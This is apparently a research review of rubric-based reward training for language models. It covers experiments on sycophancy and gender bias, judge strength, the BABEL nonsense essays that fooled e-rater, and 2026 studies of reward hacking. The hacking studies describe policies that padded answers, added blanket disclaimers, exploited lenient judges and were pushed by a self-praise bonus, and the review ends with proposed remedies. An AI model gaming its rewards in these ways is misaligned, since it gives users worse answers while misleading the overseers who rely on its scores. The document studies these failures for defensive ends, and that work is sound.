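Step 4 was necessary because the weight fitted to the rankings of one model, Gemma 3, rewarded sycophancy, which the constitution discourages. The researchers could see the mistake and reverse the weight. Models trained with a penalty instead changed their ratings of a text much less when users said they liked or disliked it. The improvement carried over from poems and math solutions to arguments, which weren't in the training data.

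A fixed list of criteria can also prevent a reward from learning some biases. In another experiment, the researchers altered preference labels to increasingly favor recommending stereotypically female jobs to women and stereotypically male jobs to men, then fitted an ordinary reward model and a rubric-based one to the same labels. As the bias in the labels grew, models trained with the ordinary reward made more stereotyped recommendations, while those trained with the rubric hardly changed. The rubric measures whether a model treats men and women differently, but not which jobs it recommends to whom, so changing the weights on its criteria can't easily make it reward the stereotype. A model that writes its own criteria to fit the labels could write one that rewards it directly.

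The gender experiment is a clean comparison of the two kinds of reward, but it measures only one bias, not the general quality of answers. One of the 329 criteria penalizes overstating certainty, so this rubric comes closer than the others to measuring hedging. The researchers adjusted political lean, helpfulness and sycophancy in their experiments, but didn't test the effect of changing that criterion's weight.

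### Better criteria, a stronger judge or a closer fit

When a rubric-trained model does better, the criteria may not be the reason. The judge could be a stronger model than the reward model it replaces, or it could have information that the reward model lacks.

The 72B model made worse choices without a checklist than with one, and training on the choices it made without one lowered the policy's scores on all four tests in the table. A stronger judge therefore can't explain the main result for checklists. When the model gave each response an overall score, it gave 100 out of 100 both to a correct Spanish translation and to garbled text in several languages. With a checklist, it gave the garbled text 0.

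The quality of the checklist also mattered. Checklists that the 72B model wrote without seeing any sample answers worked as well as those based on possible failures on InFoBench, but scored lower on FollowBench (72.8 compared with 75.3).

Gunjal and colleagues separated the effect of criteria from the effect of extra information. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on part of HealthBench and tested it on 1,000 other conversations, changing only what the judge could see.

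| What the judge saw besides the question and answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| Criteria that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Criteria that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Criteria that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The reference answer alone helped almost exactly as much as criteria written without one. The paper describes even its weakest rubric version as significantly better than the reference answer, but the difference is 0.3 points. Using a reference answer and criteria together added about four more points. Model-written criteria did about as well as the physicians' own, so a developer may not need experts to write every list of criteria if those experts have already supplied good answers.

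The weights and the negative criteria made surprisingly little difference. In a related test, the score was 37.2% with or without criteria for faults to avoid, and rose to 38.8% when the researchers removed the labels marking some criteria as more important. They suggest the model writing the rubrics was bad at guessing which mistakes the policy would make.

Tailoring the criteria also seems to help. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, a fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than criteria written for each question. Jia and colleagues found a similar effect in judging. The same judge was 86.2% accurate on RewardBench 2 when it wrote criteria from the question alone and 90.7% accurate when it first compared the two answers. Using the experts' original principles instead of the refined ones lowered accuracy to 85.4%, so refining the principles mattered about as much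 as tailoring the criteria.

The placement of the rewards could also have contributed to the result in the T5-large experiment. Wu and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to write less toxic text, using a single criterion and the same toxicity detector throughout. Giving the reward after every sentence instead of once at the end reduced the toxicity score from 0.130 to 0.081. Some of the benefit of marking errors in long answers may therefore come from indicating where they are, which a developer could also do with an overall score.

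The judge's strength is hardest to rule out as an explanation in Jia and colleagues' training experiment, where the judge had 235 billion parameters. They did compare judging accuracy at equal size, testing a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 26 million preference pairs, against the same model without that training but with their rubric system.

| Test | Reward model | Rubric system |
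|---|---|---|
| PPE Preference (Chinese) | 76.4 | 73.5 |
| RewardBench 2 | 78.2 | 75.1 |
| RM-Bench | 82.6 | 92.4 |
| JudgeBench | 73.4 | 89.5 |

The reward model did better on PPE, which measures how well a judge predicts human preferences. The rubric system did much better on RM-Bench, where the answer with better content may be shorter or plainer, and on JudgeBench, which uses difficult reasoning problems. Some of that advantage probably comes from its judge writing an analysis before deciding, while a reward model produces its score in one step. A fairer test of the criteria would allow both judges the same amount of reasoning.

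## What happens when a model is trained hard against the criteria

Early in training, a model usually earns more reward because its answers get better. Later it can earn more by meeting the criteria in ways that don't help readers. Testing organizations had the same problem with students' essays long before anyone trained a chatbot.

### Nonsense essays with top scores

Ellis Page, who developed automated essay scoring in the 1960s, distinguished the quality a teacher cares about from a measurable stand-in for it. For example, good word choice is hard to measure, but a computer can count how many of an essay's words are uncommon. E-rater, a scoring program from Educational Testing Service, uses many such stand-ins. *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) describes it as a formula that predicts an essay's score from measures of organization,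 development, vocabulary, grammar and other features.

*The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) describes how Perelman and three undergraduates set out to show what such a formula misses. In four weeks they wrote a program, BABEL, that turns one to three keywords into a meaningless essay full of long words. One sentence reads, "The reprimand should, in any case, be rapacious, abhorrent, and enthusiastic." Perelman submitted 38 BABEL essays to a practice site for the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a test for applicants to graduate school. E-rater gave 16 of them a 6, the highest score, and none less than a 4.

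Fourteen of the 16 high-scoring essays had between 950 and 999 words. Perelman had made essays of this length by randomly mixing the paragraphs of two shorter ones, so the high scores can't have depended on a sensible order. He explains that e-rater calculated organization and development from the number and average length of "discourse elements", which he takes to mean paragraphs. Barkaoui and Woodworth cite a finding that, compared with human raters, e-rater seems to overvalue organization and development and occasionally to undervalue content.

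ETS had known for years that people could fool the program. In an earlier study, experts tried to write essays that would score higher or lower than they deserved. They found it easier to get undeservedly high scores, for example by repeating paragraphs or adding transition words. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014) report in *Stumping e-rater* that later versions of the program flag such essays.

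ETS responded to BABEL with another flag. Cahill and colleagues trained a classifier that distinguished BABEL essays from real ones with 100% accuracy. It flagged only 76 of 434,656 essays from real tests, and human experts had already given all 76 the lowest score or marked them as unscorable. Perelman objects that no student could run BABEL during an exam. Students can, however, memorize rare words and pad their paragraphs. The updated e-rater flagged BABEL essays but still gave them moderate to high scores.

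It is less clear how much students gain from such tricks. Cahill and colleagues cite an experiment in which replacing up to 5% of an essay's words with rarer synonyms left 80% to 90% of scores unchanged, but Perelman points out that 5% of a 200-word essay is only ten words. He also cites ETS researchers who found that e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China more than half a point higher than human raters did. The researchers suggested that some test takers may have memorized well-organized passages at coaching schools.

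### When the judge is wrong

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studies reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured reward while the quality that reward stands for stays flat or falls. In one experiment, at the company Scale AI, a small model called Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 12,519 medical questions in each of five passes. It received scores for about a million answers, far more practice than a student can get by retaking a test. A similar experiment used science questions.

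They separated two causes. An LLM judge can wrongly credit an answer with meeting a criterion, or it can apply every criterion correctly while the rubric leaves out something important.

To find judge errors, the researchers trained the policy with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 updates, a panel of three leading models checked the policy's answers against the same criteria. The researchers then calculated

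exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

Suppose the training judge credits the policy with meeting criteria worth 10 points that it didn't meet at the previous check. If all three panel models reject criteria worth 4 of those points, the rate is 40%.

With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Some of this rise is expected, because once real improvement runs out, more of the remaining new credits will be mistakes. The weak judge's scores kept climbing while the panel's leveled off. With the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 28%. HealthBench scores rose from 0.21 to 0.29 and then slipped to 0.28 with the weak judge, while they reached 0.32 with the strong judge.

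The panel isn't a perfect standard. On a fixed set of answers labeled by medical experts, the strong judge matched the experts' labels about as well as the panel's members did (a macro-F1 of 80.2, against 79.7 to 80.9), so it may have been right in some of its disagreements with them. The weak judge scored only about four points lower, at 76.3, but the panel rejected about seven times as many of its credits during training.

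The judges made three kinds of mistake about equally often. Suppose a criterion requires an answer to say that the evidence on coffee comes from cohort studies and to explain why such studies can't prove cause.

- **Accepting part of the criterion (36%):** the answer names the studies but doesn't explain the problem.
- **Crediting what the answer doesn't say (35%):** the judge infers the explanation from context.
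- **Accepting something similar (29%):** the answer mentions "research on coffee".

The second group includes cases where an answer made the right claim but lacked the reason, contrast or qualifier the criterion required. These were 17% of all the mistakes, and they involve the supporting detail and hedging that a rubric based on discourse analysis would be designed to reward.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of judge error more directly by deliberately introducing an error. They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench with an ordinary judge, then again with a judge that added 0.5 to the score of any answer that contained self-praise. The model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after ordinary training and 36.1 after training with the bonus. The bonus probably caused the drop, since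 it was the only difference between the two training runs.

A test of general preference can miss this kind of damage. When the researchers repeated the experiment with instruction-following tasks, the bonus reduced the model's score on an instruction-following test from 31.7 to 23.7, but its score on the preference test Arena-Hard barely changed, from 10.3 to 10.5.

### When the rubric leaves something out

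Mahmoud and colleagues then compared the original model with the one trained by the strong judge on 500 medical questions. When the three panel models used the rubrics, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions. When the same models judged without the rubrics, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. They also scored both sets of answers from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
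|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved, and the answers became nearly three times as long.

The researchers think the mix of criteria explains this. When a language model sorted 12,956 criteria from the rubrics, 90.2% of the weight was presence-based, meaning an answer earns it by including something. Only 8.6% was absence-based, meaning an answer earns it by avoiding a fault. That share is probably small because faults are harder to list in advance.

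Training raised the share of weight that answers earned on presence-based criteria from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share on absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, improved most, from 26% to 60%. A disclaimer on every answer would be no more informative than a hedge on every claim.

The evidence for this explanation is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. As training went on, answers to the same question met more presence-based criteria, got longer and contained more false claims. But any two things that increase steadily during training will be correlated. A better test would be to train the same policy on rubrics that give more weight to absence-based criteria, which the researchers suggest as a next step.

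The extra errors seem to come mainly from making more claims, because meeting presence-based criteria had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were false. The extra claims may also explain part of the drop in factual correctness, since that score depended on the number of errors, however many correct claims an answer made. An answer with one or two minor errors got a 5, and one with three or four errors got a 3.

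The trained model's overall quality fell less on HealthBench questions, by 0.24 points. Absence-based criteria make up more of the weight in HealthBench rubrics (22.5%), and the paper treats the smaller drop as consistent with its explanation. But the model was trained on the other rubrics, so the balance of HealthBench's criteria can't have affected how it wrote.

The panel that judged "without the rubric" still had criteria. Its instructions named the qualities in the table and said that a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, accurate answer. The experiment therefore compares a detailed checklist with a general rubric. It doesn't show what crowd raters would prefer, and they might have agreed with the checklist, since they often like longer answers.

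### A coffee rubric that rewards padding

A small invented rubric shows how an answer with a serious fault can win. Suppose a padded answer to the coffee question begins like this and continues with several paragraphs about antioxidants and brewing:

"Yes, coffee lowers your risk. Cohort studies found 15% fewer deaths among people who drink three cups a day. These studies relied on people's memories. Ask your doctor before changing your diet."

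Answer B ("Probably a little...") mentions cohort studies and the possibility that healthier people may drink more coffee. Under the usual rubric formula, an answer also gets points for each fault it avoids, equal to that fault's weight.

| Criterion | Weight | Padded answer earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the kind of evidence | +2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gives the effect size | +2 | 2 | 0 |
| States a limitation | +1 | 1 | 1 |
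| Advises seeing a doctor | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| Overstates causation | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Reward** | | **6/8 = 0.75** | **5/8 = 0.625** |

The padded answer wins even though it presents a correlation as a cause. It also gets full credit for a figure we made up, and it loses no credit for the extra paragraphs.

If the penalty rises from 2 to 6, the padded answer gets 0.5 (6/12) and B gets 0.75 (9/12). Any penalty above 3 puts B ahead. But a heavy penalty also favors saying very little. "I don't know" avoids the fault too, so its reward rises from 0.25 to 0.5, which equals the padded answer's new reward.

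An answer that met every positive criterion without overclaiming would score 1 with either penalty. The policy can learn to write such an answer only if it produces one during training and the judge scores it correctly. Until then, the criteria's weights determine which imperfect answers the policy learns from.

### Dropping criteria at random

Several teams proposed remedies in 2026. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) remove a random part of each rubric at every training step. They grade all 16 answers to a question with the same shortened rubric, so the scores remain comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary, therefore earns reward only some of the time. The method fits with *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026), which describes rubric exploitation as overfitting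 to a single version of the rubric.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, score Qwen's answers independently. On difficult HealthBench questions, the independent score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 updates and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising, reaching 72%. Late in training, the independent score averaged 28.2% with the full rubric and 30.1% when about half of the criteria were dropped. On ResearchQA, a test of questions about research, the corresponding averages were 50.4% and 57.4%.

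Dropping criteria slowed the decline but hardly raised the peak score. Training without dropout had reached 67.5% on ResearchQA before its score fell, so stopping at the right moment would have worked better than continuing with dropout. But it is hard to know when to stop without paying for a stronger judge.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no other judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, have it write ten answers to each question, and calculate how much less likely the policy would be to write those answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to do unprompted what the criteria ask for. In each of their four training runs, the gap was smallest within 100 updates of the panel's highest score. However, the signal can't detect omissions in the rubric. With the strong judge, the signal kept improving to the end of training, though the panel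 preferred the original model when judging without the rubric.

Dropout can't correct a badly balanced rubric either. Across the ten ways to remove two of the five coffee criteria, the padded answer beats B in five, loses in three and ties in two. According to Yang, Guo and colleagues' analysis, dropout only rescales the average differences between answers, so the padded answer keeps its advantage.

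### Criteria that must hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that adding up the criteria is the main problem, because a policy can make up for missing the most important point by covering several easy ones. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured its coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on criteria written for each question, the kind used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether an answer clearly states an emergency referral.

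| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of the criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum of the criteria, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups that must hold together | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |

The model trained on summed criteria wrote about 10,900 characters in response to a prompt containing only the words "My baby has a fever". It failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, including one against burying the referral in a long answer. The shorter length limit made answers 42% shorter but barely improved appropriateness, so length alone doesn't explain the problem.

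The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the summed reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, about as much as a paraphrase changed it.

The ProRubric method has a language model sort the criteria into two to five groups. An answer earns credit for a group only if it meets all of that group's criteria. Each group also has a failure clause, which cancels the credit if the answer has a particular fault, such as delaying urgent care. A model trained this way answered the fever question in 5,300 characters and met both physicians' criteria.

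For the coffee question, the result depends on how the criteria are grouped. Suppose one group contains the kind of evidence, the limitation and the absence of overclaiming, and the other contains the effect size and the advice to see a doctor. With the original weights, B gets 5/8 and the padded answer gets 3/8. But if the effect size and the limitation swap groups, B fails both groups and gets 0, while the padded answer gets 2/8. Grouping helps only if someone has correctly judged which qualities depend on each other.

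The paper disputes Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation that the rubrics left out important faults. It shows that combining the criteria differently, without rewording them, can recover about a third of the lost appropriateness. But the failure clauses add faults that the original criteria didn't name, and removing these clauses loses 2.3 points. A judge that gives one overall score may also take account of unlisted faults. Even the best version remained 17 points below the untrained model, so both explanations could be partly right.

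The highest appropriateness score, 66.3, came from the simpler method of training the model to imitate a published set of good answers. But the model trained this way did worse on other tests, including two with multiple-choice questions in medicine and science.

### Repairing rubrics before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for gaps before the policy can exploit them. Their method has up to seven rounds of attack and repair:

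1. One language model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious fault.
2. A separate judge confirms the fault.
3. Another model revises the rubric.
4. The first answer must now lose points, and a reviewer checks that the revision hasn't damaged the other criteria.

In one of the paper's examples, an answer names Paris as the capital of France but puts it in Asia. The first rubric checked only the capital, so the repair adds a check on the location. If the coffee rubric had only its four positive criteria, the padded answer would have been a successful attack, and adding "overstates causation" could have been the repair.

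Averaged over nine test sets, the repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time. The next best method scored 74.0%, and rubrics that a model wrote without revision scored 70.1%. Accuracy fell from 77.1% to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible faults instead of writing a complete bad answer.

The researchers then trained three small policies. Repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all that adjusted for length or style. This is only indirect evidence about reward hacking, because the paper reports the finished models' results on general benchmarks, not whether an independent score fell during training.

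The remedies can't be ranked by these results because each team used different models and tests.

| Remedy | Test | Usual rubric reward | With the remedy | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop about half the criteria | hard HealthBench questions | 28.2 | 30.1 | 31.2 at the peak of ordinary training |
| Drop about half the criteria | ResearchQA | 50.4 | 57.4 | 67.5 at the peak of ordinary training |
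| Group the criteria (ProRubric) | appropriateness | 26.0 | 36.8 | 54.1 before training |
| Repair the rubric | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 30.2 | 33.6 | 28.9 before training |

Only the repaired rubrics beat the figure in the last column. But AlpacaEval measures general preference, so it may not reveal the faults that the physicians' criteria did.

### Over-optimized preference rewards

Reward models trained on preferences have the same weakness. Yang, Guo and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained a policy against such a model for a long time. An independent "gold" score rose and then fell, as it later did with rubrics.

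Rewards based on human feedback and on rubrics can encourage different faults, though both risk making answers too long. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, training on human feedback made people accept more wrong answers without making the model more accurate. Rubric training has produced long answers with many disclaimers and items nobody asked for.

Some of the remedies are similar too. Developers can combine several preference reward models so that a policy can less easily exploit the mistakes of one, much as dropout keeps a policy from relying on one criterion. Yang, Guo and colleagues point out that combining models requires training and running extra ones, while dropping criteria adds no calls to the judge.

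A fair comparison would train two copies of the same model on the same questions, one against a preference reward and the other against a rubric, and let both drift equally far from the starting model. Researchers would track both with the same independent measure, well past the point where the scores peak. The rubric experiments described here didn't include a preference-trained model, and earlier comparisons of the two rewards mostly tested finished models.

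The result could depend on which independent measure is used. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two LLM judges compared answers from before and after rubric training without seeing a rubric. Both preferred the untrained model in medicine and the trained one in creative writing, but in science one judge preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%. Experts with time to check the answers would be a better standard where developers can afford them.

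Rubrics do make a decline easier to investigate. Mahmoud and colleagues could sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type because the judge had recorded a verdict and a reason for each. A preference reward model gives only a total score, so a developer would have to work out what had gone wrong from the answers.
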